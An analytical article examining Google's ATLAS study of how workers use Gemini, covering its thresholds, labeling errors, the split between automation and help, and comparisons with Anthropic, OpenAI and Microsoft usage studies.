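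Labeling errors can affect the results even when they depend only on whether a task appears. ATLAS counts a task as used when at least 25 people worldwide have tried it. Every cluster kept in the data has at least 10 users, and Gemini gives the whole cluster one label, so three small clusters with the same wrong label, or a single larger one, are enough to make an unused task look used. ATLAS can also miss a task that people do use if Gemini keeps choosing a similar one instead. Both errors can affect rarely used tasks, but not those with thousands of users. ATLAS does not estimate which error is more common.

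Neither approach helps when a private conversation is misclassified as work. Over ten thousand conversations in the sample concern mechanics' tasks such as testing components, rewiring and inspecting parts for wear, and Google uses them as evidence that manual workers use AI. But do-it-yourself car repair is among the ten home activities for which Americans use Gemini most relative to the time they spend on them. If the sample held 100,000 private conversations about car repair (an invented number), an error rate of 6.3% would add 6,300 car owners' conversations to the mechanics' total.

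## How many jobs use AI, and for how much of the work

Google's researchers found some AI use in 68% of occupations and 21% of tasks. They call this use broad but shallow, because occupations with some AI use usually had it in only a minority of their tasks. Both percentages depend heavily on how many users the researchers required before they counted an occupation or task as using AI. Neither is a share of workers or of working time.

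### Fifty users for an occupation, 25 for a task

Iscenko and colleagues count an occupation as using AI if at least 50 people worldwide in the sample used Gemini for its tasks. Of 761 occupations, 68% met this threshold. Those occupations account for 88.4% of US civilian employment, which Google rounds up to 90% in its announcement.

The 88.4% includes everyone in those occupations, whether or not they use AI. Once 50 people anywhere in the world have asked Gemini about accountants' tasks, every accountant in the United States counts toward the figure. The share of Americans who use AI is much smaller. In a 2026 survey that Iscenko and colleagues cite, 49% of US adults had used a chatbot.

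For a single task, the threshold is 25 users worldwide, and about 20% of the tasks in O*NET passed it. The researchers then work out each occupation's task saturation:

task saturation = listed tasks with at least 25 users ÷ all listed tasks.

In 29% of occupations, no task passed. Among the other 71%, the median saturation was 21%. Only about 36% of all occupations were above that level, so the median for all occupations must be lower.

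| Share of an occupation's tasks with at least 25 users | Share of occupations | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | |
| At least a quarter | about 30% | 44–50% |
| At least half | 11% | 26–31% |
| At least three quarters | 3% | 9–10% |

The employment figures are ranges because the official statistics sometimes combine several O*NET occupations into one. The low end includes a combined group only if every occupation in it passed, while the high end includes any group in which at least one did.

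AI use looks considerably less shallow when measured by share of workers, as in the last column. Only 11% of occupations have AI users for at least half of their tasks, but those occupations employ more than a quarter of American workers. Some of the difference is real, because many people work in offices, but some probably comes from the 25-user threshold, which large occupations can reach more easily than small ones.

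The two thresholds can also give different results. If 60 people use Gemini for an occupation's work, spread evenly over four tasks, the occupation counts as using AI but none of its tasks do. If 30 people all use it for the same task, that task counts but the occupation doesn't.

### Why 21% of tasks is not 21% of the work

Task saturation gives every listed task the same weight, however much time it takes. Some of O*NET's tasks come up every hour and others once a year or less, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), which used the same database. An occupation has about 20 listed tasks on average. Suppose four of an accountant's 20 tasks have enough AI users to count, giving a saturation of 20%. Those four tasks may take up only a few days a year if each is done annually, or most of her week if they include checking each day's transactions.

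Low saturation can therefore hide a large change. If a clerk has ten listed tasks but spends 90% of the day on one of them, typing in data from forms, AI could take over that task completely and the occupation's saturation would be 10%. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that their coverage results offer "possible support" for the idea that AI mainly complements existing work. The support is weak, because saturation would be just as low if AI had replaced people in the few tasks that fill most of their time.

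The study also weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of their importance, which made little difference. But importance is a poor measure of the time a task takes. An accountant's most important task may be signing off the annual accounts, which takes an afternoon. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) is more useful here because it weights tasks by estimates of working time, based on O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

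The 21% doesn't describe a typical worker either, because it combines the tasks of everyone who used Gemini. Suppose an accountant's job consists of 20 tasks, and 100 accountants use AI for one task each, with 25 on each of four tasks. The occupation's saturation is 20%, but each of these accountants has used AI for only 5% of the tasks. If another 1,000 accountants never use it, the average across all 1,100 is under half a percent. An individual can also be far above the occupation's figure, for example if she uses AI for 15 tasks and few of her colleagues have tried it on them.

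Journalists often missed these distinctions. The Axios story referred to the "average worker", and PPC Land, a news site for marketers, wrote that within any given job AI "covers roughly a fifth of the work". The mistake is understandable because the title of Google's own chart of the results refers to how many of "their tasks" workers are using AI for.

### How the threshold affects the result

The table below shows an invented occupation with 20 tasks, first in a sample like Google's and then in one with twice as many users. People behave the same way in both.

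| Number of tasks | Users per task | Counted? | Users per task, larger sample | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 to 400 | Yes | 120 to 800 | Yes |
| 1 | 25 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| 1 | 24 | No | 48 | Yes |
| 3 | 13 to 20 | No | 26 to 40 | Yes |
| 12 | Under 10 | No | Under 20 | No |
| **Task saturation** | **4 of 20 = 20%** | | **8 of 20 = 40%** | |

In the first sample, the task with 24 users is not counted, while the tasks with 25 and 400 users count equally. One more user on the 24-user task would raise saturation to 25%. Doubling the sample doubles saturation, even though nobody has started using AI for anything new.

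Google could easily have drawn a larger sample from products with over a billion monthly users. That would almost certainly have produced a figure higher than 21%, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. Use is uneven across tasks: half of those that passed the threshold had less than a fifth of the average number of interactions. If many more tasks lie just below the threshold, a larger sample would raise the figure considerably. A future version of ATLAS could also report deeper use simply because it included more conversations, so comparisons over time would need samples of the same size.

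Twenty-five users worldwide is a very low threshold for saying that an occupation uses AI for a task. A stricter definition, such as one worker in ten, would probably give a figure well below 21%. To apply one, Google would need to know how many people do each task, which O*NET doesn't record.

Labeling errors can raise or lower saturation. Suppose 400 people use AI for one task and nobody uses it for the two most similar tasks. If Gemini wrongly assigns 40 users to each of those two, three tasks count instead of one. But if only 60 people use AI for the first task and Gemini splits them evenly among the three, each gets 20 users and none counts. Errors therefore probably raise saturation in occupations with heavy use and lower it where use is light. They may partly explain the very high saturation of human resources specialists and software testers, two of the occupations with users for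 at least three quarters of their tasks.

### Occupations with the most and least use

Iscenko and colleagues compared each occupation's share of US work conversations with its share of US employment to see which occupations use AI most. Computing, business and finance, and arts and media had a larger share of conversations than of employment, while sales, transport and food service had a smaller one. The most over-represented individual occupations were financial analysts, market research analysts, software developers and network administrators. The most under-represented were home health aides, fast-food workers, cashiers and retail salespeople.

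These rankings use the difference between the two shares, so large occupations are more likely to appear in them. If an occupation has 3% of employment and 1% of conversations, the gap is two percentage points. A small occupation with 0.1% of employment would never appear near the bottom, because even with no conversations its gap is only a tenth of a point. Cashiers and retail salespeople probably do use AI little at work, but they are on the list partly because there are so many of them.

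Market research analysts, financial analysts and software testers also rank high in use of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), which supports their place at the top of the list. People used Gemini in most legal occupations, but the number of conversations was modest. That could mean that lawyers use AI sparingly, or that they prefer specialized legal products.

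Occupations with no recorded use are harder to interpret. The largest include food preparation workers and fast-food cooks, who have little reason to consult a chatbot at work, but also short-term substitute teachers, some of whom surely plan lessons with AI. Substitutes rarely mention their status when they ask for a lesson plan, so Gemini would probably assign the request to an ordinary teaching job. Police patrol officers also had no task with 25 users, although they write many reports. They may use other software for that, or their employers may forbid chatbots. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution with Claude's records, where the choice of product, employers' policies and how much of the work is digital affect which occupations appear.

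### Mechanics and other manual workers

AI use extends to manual work, though unevenly. Nearly a third of heavily physical occupations had no observed use. In most of the others, people seem to use AI for the thinking that goes with the physical work. For example, about 44% of the tasks listed for industrial machinery mechanics are manual, compared with 12.5% in the median occupation. In thousands of conversations, these mechanics, or people with similar questions, used AI to analyse test results and machine error messages. Electronics repairers and shipping clerks also had more manual work than usual and high AI use.

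Car mechanics, whose listed tasks are 83% manual, asked AI about the physical tasks themselves, such as rewiring. Their conversations involved images or video more than twice as often as the average work conversation. According to Axios, the researchers found more blue-collar use of AI than they expected, including electricians looking for wiring diagrams and car repairers looking for engine maps.

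In the announcement, Iscenko and Strand described this kind of use as "using AI to create images or video". The full report defines it more broadly, as any use that involves images or video. That would include a mechanic sending a photograph of a worn brake pad to get a diagnosis, though she would still have to replace the pad herself.

These conversations are good evidence that chatbots can be useful in manual trades but poor evidence of how many tradespeople use them. Even if ten thousand conversations about car repair from around the world were all about paid work, they could come from a small fraction of the world's mechanics.

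### Differences between countries

People in rich countries use AI much more. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person goes with about 0.9% more conversations per person in the Gemini app and AI Mode. On that trend, a country ten times as rich as another has about eight times as many conversations per person. These counts include conversations unrelated to work, but a map of work conversations alone looks broadly similar.

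The researchers adjusted for Gemini's popularity in each country, since otherwise a country where most people prefer ChatGPT would seem to use little AI. They used estimates of each chatbot's share of web traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics company. The estimates cover the Gemini app but not AI Mode, so the researchers had to assume that AI Mode is popular in the same places. The 0.9 is therefore approximate, but the gap between countries is too large for the adjustment to have caused it. The fifth of countries with the most use have 11% of the population and 30% of the conversations, while the fifth with the least have 17% and 2%, which is less than a twentieth as many conversations per person as in the top fifth.

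Income only partly explains how much countries use AI. Chile, Peru, Brazil and Türkiye are among the heavier users, while India and Russia are in the second-lowest fifth. The gap between richer and poorer countries also appears when only free services are counted, so subscription costs can't be the whole reason. Poor internet access explains part of the gap. Counting only people who are online nearly triples the usage figure for sub-Saharan Africa, but the region still trails richer ones.

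Iscenko and colleagues also found that the kinds of work differ between the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the rest of the world. Financial analysts, software developers and accountants were more prominent in the OECD, while graphic designers, photographers, data entry keyers and typists were more prominent elsewhere. Arts, design and media accounted for 15.9% of work conversations outside the OECD and 9.4% within it.

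The thresholds count users worldwide, which affects the American figures. If 25 typists in Brazil and Nigeria use Gemini for a task, the task counts as reached by AI and raises the saturation of their occupation. The researchers then weight that occupation by US employment. The published figures don't show how many occupations or tasks would meet the thresholds with American users alone. The number would be no higher, and it could be considerably lower in jobs where most AI users are outside the United States.

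### What AI could do and what people use it for

Before records of this kind existed, researchers estimated exposure by judging tasks one at a time. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), the first version of the estimate that Google cites, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone was enough, 0.5 if extra software was needed, and 0 otherwise. About 15% of tasks met this standard with a chatbot alone, and between 47% and 56% did once extra software was included. The paper does not predict when, or whether, people would adopt the technology.

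The gap between what AI could do and what people do with it seems large when measured by tasks, 20% of which are in use by Google's count, but smaller when measured by workers. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, counting tasks that need extra software at half weight, and as much as 49% counting those tasks at full weight. Google's equivalent for observed use is 26% to 31%, already above the lower estimate.

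People can use AI for a task without saving much time. A task counts as exposed if AI could finish it in half the time, but it can pass Google's threshold because 25 people asked for a quick explanation. Mouchel and colleagues found that people had used Claude for many tasks that newer ratings classed as unexposed. These made up 12% to 24% of the tasks with recorded use, depending on the version of their index. Most involved some drafting or paperwork in a job that mainly required something else.

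The reported gap between AI's potential and its actual use also depends on how much weight researchers give to software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the 2023 estimates with different weights. The number of Americans working in occupations with an exposure score above one half rose from 5.5 million when such software got no weight to 74.1 million when it got full weight. They call the choice of weight one that no data can settle.

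Any remaining gap has several possible explanations, with different consequences for workers. AI may be able to do the task, but employers haven't yet bought the software or reorganized the work, in which case use could grow quickly even if the models stopped improving. Lawyers may already be using AI through a product that Google can't see. Or the original rating may have been wrong. Court reporters scored 0.96 for exposure in 2023, but only 0.21 in the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that was adjusted to fit recorded use of Claude. For that version, AI models had to consider the whole task and its working conditions. Paralegals scored 0.53 in 2023 and 0.86 in the adjusted version.

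*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore does not treat a lack of recorded use as proof that AI is no help. It found no matching requests to Claude in August 2025 for 85% of tasks, but gave those tasks an exposure of 5% instead of zero because it assumes AI can offer useful tips for almost any task. The 5% is a guess, but it is more plausible than zero, especially as models have improved much since then.

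*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) points out that recorded use of AI doesn't show that workers have come to rely on it. If 25 accountants each ask Gemini one question about depreciation, the task counts the same as if all 25 had stopped calculating depreciation themselves.

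## Whether workers asked AI to do the task or to help with it

Google's figures imply that people tried to hand a whole task to AI in roughly one in eight work conversations and asked for some kind of help in the rest. Headlines about AI helping workers depend on this finding, but the researchers tested the step behind it less than any other. They report how often their software correctly identified jobs and tasks, but not how often it correctly identified whether people wanted the task done or help with it.

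### Five kinds of request

Iscenko and colleagues sorted work conversations under five labels. The definitions below paraphrase theirs, and the requests are invented.

| Label | What the person wants from AI | Example request from an accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Task automation | To carry out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish | "Prepare this client's tax return from the figures below, ready to file." |
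| Partial drafting and generation | A substantial draft, template or component that still needs heavy editing, more data or a place in a larger piece of work | "Draft a letter explaining the late payment. I'll add the dates and amounts." |
| Review and refinement | To edit or check something a person has written | "Check my notes to these accounts for inconsistencies." |
| Ideation and strategy | To act as a thought partner | "Should this client lease the vans or buy them? Talk me through it." |
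| Information retrieval and learning | Facts or a tutorial related to the task | "How long does a sole trader have to keep receipts?" |

Only the first label counts as automation. A draft that needs heavy editing counts as help, even if AI wrote nearly all of it.

The light Gemini model that had matched clusters to jobs also chose these labels. It used each cluster's summary, occupation and task to pick the label that best described the role people had asked AI to play.

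### Attempted automation by type of task

| Type of task | Share of tasks in O*NET | Share of work interactions | Conversations seeking automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine thinking | 35% | 65% | Under 10% |
| Routine thinking | about 15% | about 21% | Over 25% |
| Dealing with people | 22% | 9% | Lower still |
| Manual | 28% | 5% | Lower still |

The shares for routine thinking are the totals for all thinking tasks minus non-routine thinking. "Lower still" means automation was rarer than in either kind of thinking work.

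In work with people, such as handling employee relations or finding and interviewing vendors, users mostly wanted drafts, ideas or information. In manual work, they overwhelmingly wanted information, for example on how to test part of a vehicle or set up an employee's computer.

Some journalists applied the first row of the table to all work. *グーグルがGeminiの1500万件データを分析、職場での自動化は10パーセント未満と判明* (2026), from the Japanese mobile phone news site ケータイ Watch, put workplace automation at under 10% in its headline. Axios named the right kind of work but gave the figure as a share of all Gemini interactions. Attempts to automate non-routine thinking tasks would be under 6.5% even of work interactions. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reported the figure correctly and also called the sorting software preliminary.

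Google made the mistake easy to make by leaving the figure for routine thinking work out of both the announcement and the full report's executive summary. In the announcement, Iscenko and Strand gave the much lower figure for non-routine thinking work. Readers learn that people tried to automate more than a quarter of routine thinking work only when they reach the report's section on what users wanted.

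Google's text gives no automation rate for all work, but the table allows a rough estimate:

0.65 × 10% + 0.21 × 25% ≈ 12%.

This estimate is approximate because the 10% is an upper limit and the 25% is a lower limit. Rates of 6% and 30% would give a total of about 10%, while 9% and 40% would give about 14%. The estimate also leaves out work with people and manual work, which could add at most slightly more than one percentage point.

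So the misreported "under 10%" is not far from the likely total, but it doesn't show the differences between jobs. On the same rough estimate, routine thinking tasks account for about a fifth of work interactions but nearly half of the attempts at automation. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide for a bookkeeping clerk, whose work is mostly tasks of this kind.

Mistakes about the type of task affect the rows of the table more than the total. If the software files a routine conversation under non-routine work, that doesn't change whether the worker wanted AI to do the task or help with it, so the overall rate stays the same. Random mistakes of this kind would make the rates for routine and non-routine thinking work look more alike than they are, so the true gap could be wider than Google found.

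### One label for a whole cluster

A larger problem is that Gemini gave each cluster only one label, and the average cluster, across work and private use, contained about 27 conversations. Suppose 27 accountants ask about tax returns for small businesses. Ten want a finished return, and 17 want a draft to complete themselves. If Gemini labels the cluster as drafting, ATLAS records 27 requests for drafts and none for automation, even though 37% of the accountants tried to delegate the whole task.

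The error can also overstate automation. Suppose another cluster has eight people who want the whole task done, five who want a draft, five who want a review, five who want to discuss strategy and four who want information. Automation is the most common aim, so Gemini may well choose it for all 27, although 19 of them wanted help.

Giving each cluster one label generally exaggerates whatever is most common. If two in five people in every cluster wanted a draft and one in five wanted the whole task done, ATLAS would probably report no automation. Since most people seem to want help of some kind, the method probably understates automation overall, though the published figures can't show whether it does.

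How much it hides depends on whether people who delegate a task end up in the same clusters as people who want help with it, which probably happens often. The software groups conversations by their summaries, which the researchers designed for identifying jobs and tasks. If one accountant asks for a tax return to be done and another asks for help with one, the summaries of their conversations could be almost identical. The problem may be smaller for requests sent by software, where a cluster about reading totals from receipts might consist almost entirely of delegated tasks.

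Before Gemini chooses a label, it writes each cluster's summary from a sample of the conversations in it, so the summary may leave out a few people who wanted something different.

The study's validation appendix gives no accuracy figure for the five labels, so it doesn't show how much this matters. The researchers could have tested the labels by specifying what the imaginary worker wanted in each synthetic conversation. They could also have had their annotators label the clusters independently, although annotators reading a summary would not have known about the ten accountants in a cluster labeled as drafting.

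Without such a test, the 12% could be too low or too high. If the software missed half of all attempts at automation and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be about 24%. If it caught every attempt but also labeled one in 20 requests for help as automation, the true rate would be about 7%.

### Drafts, finished tasks and junior staff

Even with a perfect reading of a conversation, it takes judgment to distinguish a request for a substantial draft from a request for a finished task. In an accounting example from Iscenko and colleagues, the assigned task is to prepare tax returns, and the user asks AI to verify specific transactions. They count the request as partial drafting because the return still has to be prepared. But if Gemini had matched the same conversation to the task of verifying transactions, the request could have counted as automation. The label therefore depends on the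 exact task, which the software identified correctly in fewer than a quarter of its tests on synthetic conversations.

Whether workers appear to ask AI to do a task or to help with it also depends on how broadly O*NET defines the task. One conversation can finish a narrow task such as entering data from a form, but it can hardly finish a broad one such as planning a company's strategy. If O*NET tends to divide routine work into narrower tasks, which seems likely, some of the gap between routine and non-routine work comes from how O*NET defines tasks.

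Splitting up the work can hide automation too. A program might prepare a tax return in 40 steps, such as reading a receipt, choosing an expense category or checking a total, and send Gemini a separate request for each. Nobody works on the return until it is finished, but each request on its own looks like a small part of a larger task, so ATLAS could record 40 cases of help. The same would happen on a smaller scale if an accountant worked through a return in several separate chats.

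Other researchers define automation differently, which is one reason Anthropic reports a much higher share of it. To see how much the definition could matter, suppose that 30% of Google's work conversations produced drafts (an invented figure) and that the AI did most of the work in half of those. Counting that half as automation would raise its share from 12% to 27%.

An AI draft can also replace the work of someone who isn't in the conversation. In many accounting firms, a junior prepares the first version of a return and a senior colleague corrects it. If the senior accountant corrects a first version from Gemini instead, AI has taken over the junior's part of the work. ATLAS still records this as collaboration, because its labels describe only the relationship between AI and the person who typed the request.

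Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted between 10 and 19 July 2026, just before Google published ATLAS. Researchers asked whether AI now handled all or nearly all of any task that respondents or their teams had previously given to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten kinds of task. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%.

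These answers are compatible with Google's 12%, because the survey measures a share of workers and Google measured a share of conversations. A worker who delegated one task to AI and asked it for help with 50 others would count fully in the survey. Respondents also judged for themselves how much AI had taken over. As Epoch AI notes, a task can move to AI without the coworker losing her job. But the survey shows that a fairly large minority of workers had seen AI take over something a person used to do for them, and Google could easily have labeled such cases as help.

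### After the conversation

The labels are based on what the worker asked for, so they don't show whether AI ended up doing the task. Suppose one accountant asks Gemini for a finished tax return, finds a serious error and prepares the return herself. Another asks for a rough draft, likes it and sends it to the client unchanged. ATLAS would record the first conversation as automation and the second as help, even though only the second accountant used the AI's work.

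Drafting is especially uncertain because its definition depends on whether the output would need substantial editing before the task was complete, which Gemini has to guess from a summary. Two accountants might send the same request, but only the more careful one would edit the output.

The share of conversations is also a poor measure of the amount of work involved, which is what an employer deciding how many accountants to hire would care about. If workers handed over a two-hour task in 12 of 100 conversations and saved ten minutes in each of the other 88, automation would account for 12% of conversations but 62% of the time saved (24 of about 39 hours). These numbers are invented, and automated tasks may often be short ones, such as reformatting a list.

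### Why the authors reported the result anyway

Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They call the labeling a "challenging task" and their method a preliminary attempt. They note that one cluster can contain several intentions, and that they can't tell how much of a larger piece of work AI completed because they can't see what happens outside Gemini.

The researchers published the result to give readers some idea of how far different kinds of work might be open to full automation, compared with more collaborative uses. They particularly emphasize the difference between routine and non-routine thinking work, which they consider "potentially meaningful".

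The case for a real difference between the two kinds of work is reasonable. If the labels were mostly noise, the automation rates should have been similar, but one is at least two and a half times the other. The narrow wording of routine tasks may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. The rates themselves are less certain, because grouping conversations and counting drafts as help could both make automation look rarer than it was. The claim that use is "overwhelmingly collaborative" depends on those rates, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison between kinds of work.

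The authors caution that even if the true rate of automation is much higher, automating tasks from end to end doesn't necessarily automate a job, because somebody still has to coordinate the work and do the remaining tasks.

### Routine work and the theory of 2003

Google's researchers separated routine from non-routine work because of an older theory about computers. Before language models, a programmer had to spell out every step a computer would take. Programmers could do this for payroll but not for calming an angry client, which people can do but can't fully explain.

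Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in 2003 that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and complement them in solving non-routine problems and in complex communication. Spreadsheets, for instance, took over accountants' arithmetic and gave them more time and better figures for advising clients. The theory also helped explain why employment in rich countries shifted toward both well-paid and badly paid occupations, because many jobs in the middle, such as clerical work, consisted largely of routine tasks.

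People use Gemini most for the kinds of tasks that older computers were least able to do. Non-routine thinking tasks make up nearly twice as large a share of work interactions as they do of O*NET's task list. Routine thinking tasks are also over-represented, but only by a factor of about 1.4. A language model learns from examples of human writing and doesn't need written rules for each task, so it can attempt a fraud analysis or a marketing plan that no programmer could have specified step by step.

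People's requests fit the 2003 theory better, but only loosely. People try to automate routine thinking tasks more often than non-routine ones, which they mostly want help with. Yet up to three quarters of conversations about routine thinking tasks were requests for help. Non-routine tasks also make up a large share of attempted automation, despite their low automation rate, because they are so common in the data. At the limits Google gives, they account for up to 6.5 of the 12 percentage points of attempted automation, and routine tasks for at least 5.25. Perhaps half of the attempts to automate work therefore involve tasks that, under the theory, computers should only have helped with.

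Machines may do a lot of routine work even though only a small share of Gemini conversations are routine. Accountants, for example, rarely ask Gemini to add up a column of figures because their spreadsheets already do it. The routine tasks that people bring to a chatbot may be mainly those that ordinary software handles badly, such as copying figures from invoices with different layouts.

Non-routine tasks don't necessarily require much skill. Iscenko and colleagues estimated the expertise each task requires by measuring how rare and specialized the words in its description are. When they compared Gemini use with O*NET's list at each level of expertise, use was most over-represented in thinking tasks that need the least expertise, especially non-routine ones. Common examples were rewriting material such as news reports in specified languages, and writing and reviewing specifications for goods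 to be purchased. Firms often give work like this to junior staff.

The theory's distinction between substituting for workers and complementing them also differs from Google's distinction between automation and help. Autor, Levy and Murnane asked whether computers made employers want more or less of a worker's labour. The accountant's request for help shows that she found AI useful, but not whether her employer will want more accountants.

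## What other AI companies found in their own records

Other AI companies also found that people often use AI for help, but Anthropic found several times as much automation as the roughly 12% that Google's figures imply. Use of Anthropic's chat service has been split almost evenly between help and automation since early 2025. Among customers who connect their own software to its models, automation made up about three quarters of requests in late 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft sorted requests in other ways, so their results are harder to compare with Google's.

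### Anthropic's figures since early 2025

Anthropic publishes its usage studies in a series called the Economic Index. For the first edition, Handa and colleagues analyzed over four million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and classified 57% as augmentation and 43% as automation. The January and March 2026 editions each used a million conversations from a single week, plus a million records from the company's API.

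| Date of data | Help on Claude.ai | Automation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | | sharply lower |

The first row differs from the original 57% and 43% because *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) restated the early figures to include a remainder that fitted neither category. The original figures add up to 100%, so they presumably left that remainder out. On the restated figures, automation rose by four percentage points between January and November 2025, whereas comparing the original 43% with 45% suggests a rise of two.

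The trend between those dates was uneven. In August 2025 automation overtook help, mainly because more people gave Claude a task and let it finish with little further discussion. These "directive" conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. The company had also switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations, though it describes the effect of such switches as modest.

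The mix of users also changes. According to PPC Land, which also reported the 53% for February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with one instruction. An influx of new users could raise the automation share even if nobody changed their habits. With so few samples, a swing of four or five points is weak evidence of a trend.

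For the newest edition, *Cadences*, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week. Its main text gives no overall split between help and automation, but it shows large differences between products. When people wrote a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat service or in Cowork, its agent for general work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

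Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more for the same kind of output. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet, a mid-range model. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, and Google left its own coding agent out of ATLAS.

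Continuous sampling also showed that requests about tax were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. All three days fall within Google's two-week sample, so its figures for accountants probably reflect an unusual period.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a later edition. Its Economic Index web page was last updated on 26 June 2026. In November the company published *Working with AI*, a set of interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. An unrelated Microsoft study has the same title. The interviews cover layoffs, hiring and the reorganization of work, and don't update the shares in the table.

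### Requests from customers' own software

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation. The share was still about three quarters in November, when 74% of API records concerned work, compared with 46% of chat conversations. Directive requests made up 64% of API records and 32% of chat conversations.

Some of these requests resemble office jobs. Office and administrative tasks, such as sorting emails, drafting replies and scheduling meetings, rose by three percentage points in three months, to 13% of API records. A small group of requests also involved building and maintaining systems that process invoices. According to *Learning curves* by Anthropic (2026), automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API traffic by February.

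The difference between Anthropic's chat and API traffic is more informative than any comparison between companies, because Anthropic sampled both from the same week and classified both with the same labels. It is the best available evidence that Google's paid API traffic, which ATLAS leaves out, would contain more automation than Google's other traffic.

However, 75% is probably too high an estimate of the work that AI took over. Each of Anthropic's API records contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Directive requests involve minimal back-and-forth, and a record of a single exchange can hardly show any, so this format makes API records more likely to be classified as automation.

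Claude rated only 49% of API records and 67% of chat conversations as successful. If the 75% of API requests that were automated succeeded as often as the rest, only about 37% of API records would be tasks that somebody delegated and AI completed. Claude was rating its own work, and seeing one exchange at a time may have made success harder to recognize.

The 75% figure is also a year old. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data, though the main text gives no new percentage. It described the increase in augmentation as slight. If both descriptions are right, most of the drop in automation must have been matched by a rise in records that fit neither category.

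The growth of Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, is a likely reason for the fall in automation. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller requests, and Anthropic labels each one separately, as it would the 40 steps of the hypothetical tax return. PPC Land also attributed the fall to how workflows are classified, though Anthropic's main text does not give that explanation. If that explanation is correct, the automation share fell just as people were delegating longer jobs.

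### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), used automated classifiers on about a million conversations from consumer accounts, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. It divided messages into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (requesting an output such as an email or a piece of code) and expressing (neither), rather than into automation and augmentation. Of all messages, 49% were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among messages about work, 56% were doing.

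"Doing" includes both an accountant's finished tax return and a rough paragraph that she will rewrite, so that 56% is not an automation rate. Writing was the most common use at work, and about two thirds of all writing requests were for ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. Google's researchers would count most editing and critiquing as help. Chatterji and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a low rate of automation by Google's definition, though it shows that people at work often want a product and not just advice.

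In April 2026, OpenAI also published a framework in which Richmond put 18% of jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation, according to Iscenko and colleagues. The framework sorts occupations by risk rather than counting requests, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Google's 12%. Most requests that month could have been for help even if nearly one job in five was at risk.

Microsoft's main study is also titled *Working with AI*. Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from the first nine months of 2024, recording what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. If an accountant asks how to fix a spreadsheet formula, for example, her goal is to analyze figures, but the AI is teaching her to use software. In 40% of conversations, the user's and the AI's activities did not overlap.

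Google's labels don't capture this distinction. The accountant got help that a colleague in technical support might otherwise have given, so AI did part of that colleague's job. ATLAS would record only the help to the accountant. Tomlinson and colleagues didn't measure effects on employment, and they warned against assuming that occupations will disappear because AI performs similar activities.

A later Microsoft study, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), covered 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and technology dominated on desktop computers during office hours. The researchers did not divide requests into automation and help, but their results suggest that the mix of phone and computer use affects how much work-related use a company finds in its records.

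### Why Google found less automation than Anthropic

Google's researchers asked how much of a task the person wanted AI to do, while Anthropic's researchers asked how much the person took part. Anthropic's researchers count directive requests and "feedback loops", in which the user hands over a task and sends back corrections as needed, as automation. They count learning, working on a task with Claude over several rounds, and asking Claude to check one's own work as augmentation.

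The table applies both definitions to some invented requests. The labels are judgments based on the published definitions, since neither company classified these examples.

| What the accountant does | Google's label | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a finished tax return and gets it in one reply | Automation | Automation |
| Asks for a rough letter and adds the dates herself | Help | Probably automation |
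| Asks AI to translate one receipt for a tax return | Probably help | Automation |
| Asks AI to check her notes | Help | Help |
| Works with AI for ten rounds until the return is finished | Possibly automation | Probably help |

The second and third rows are probably far more common than the last, since drafting and translating are among the most common uses of chatbots. Anthropic's definition should therefore produce a higher automation rate than Google's even if the two companies had identical customers. Anthropic notes that translating a paragraph counts as highly automated even though Claude has few decisions to make.

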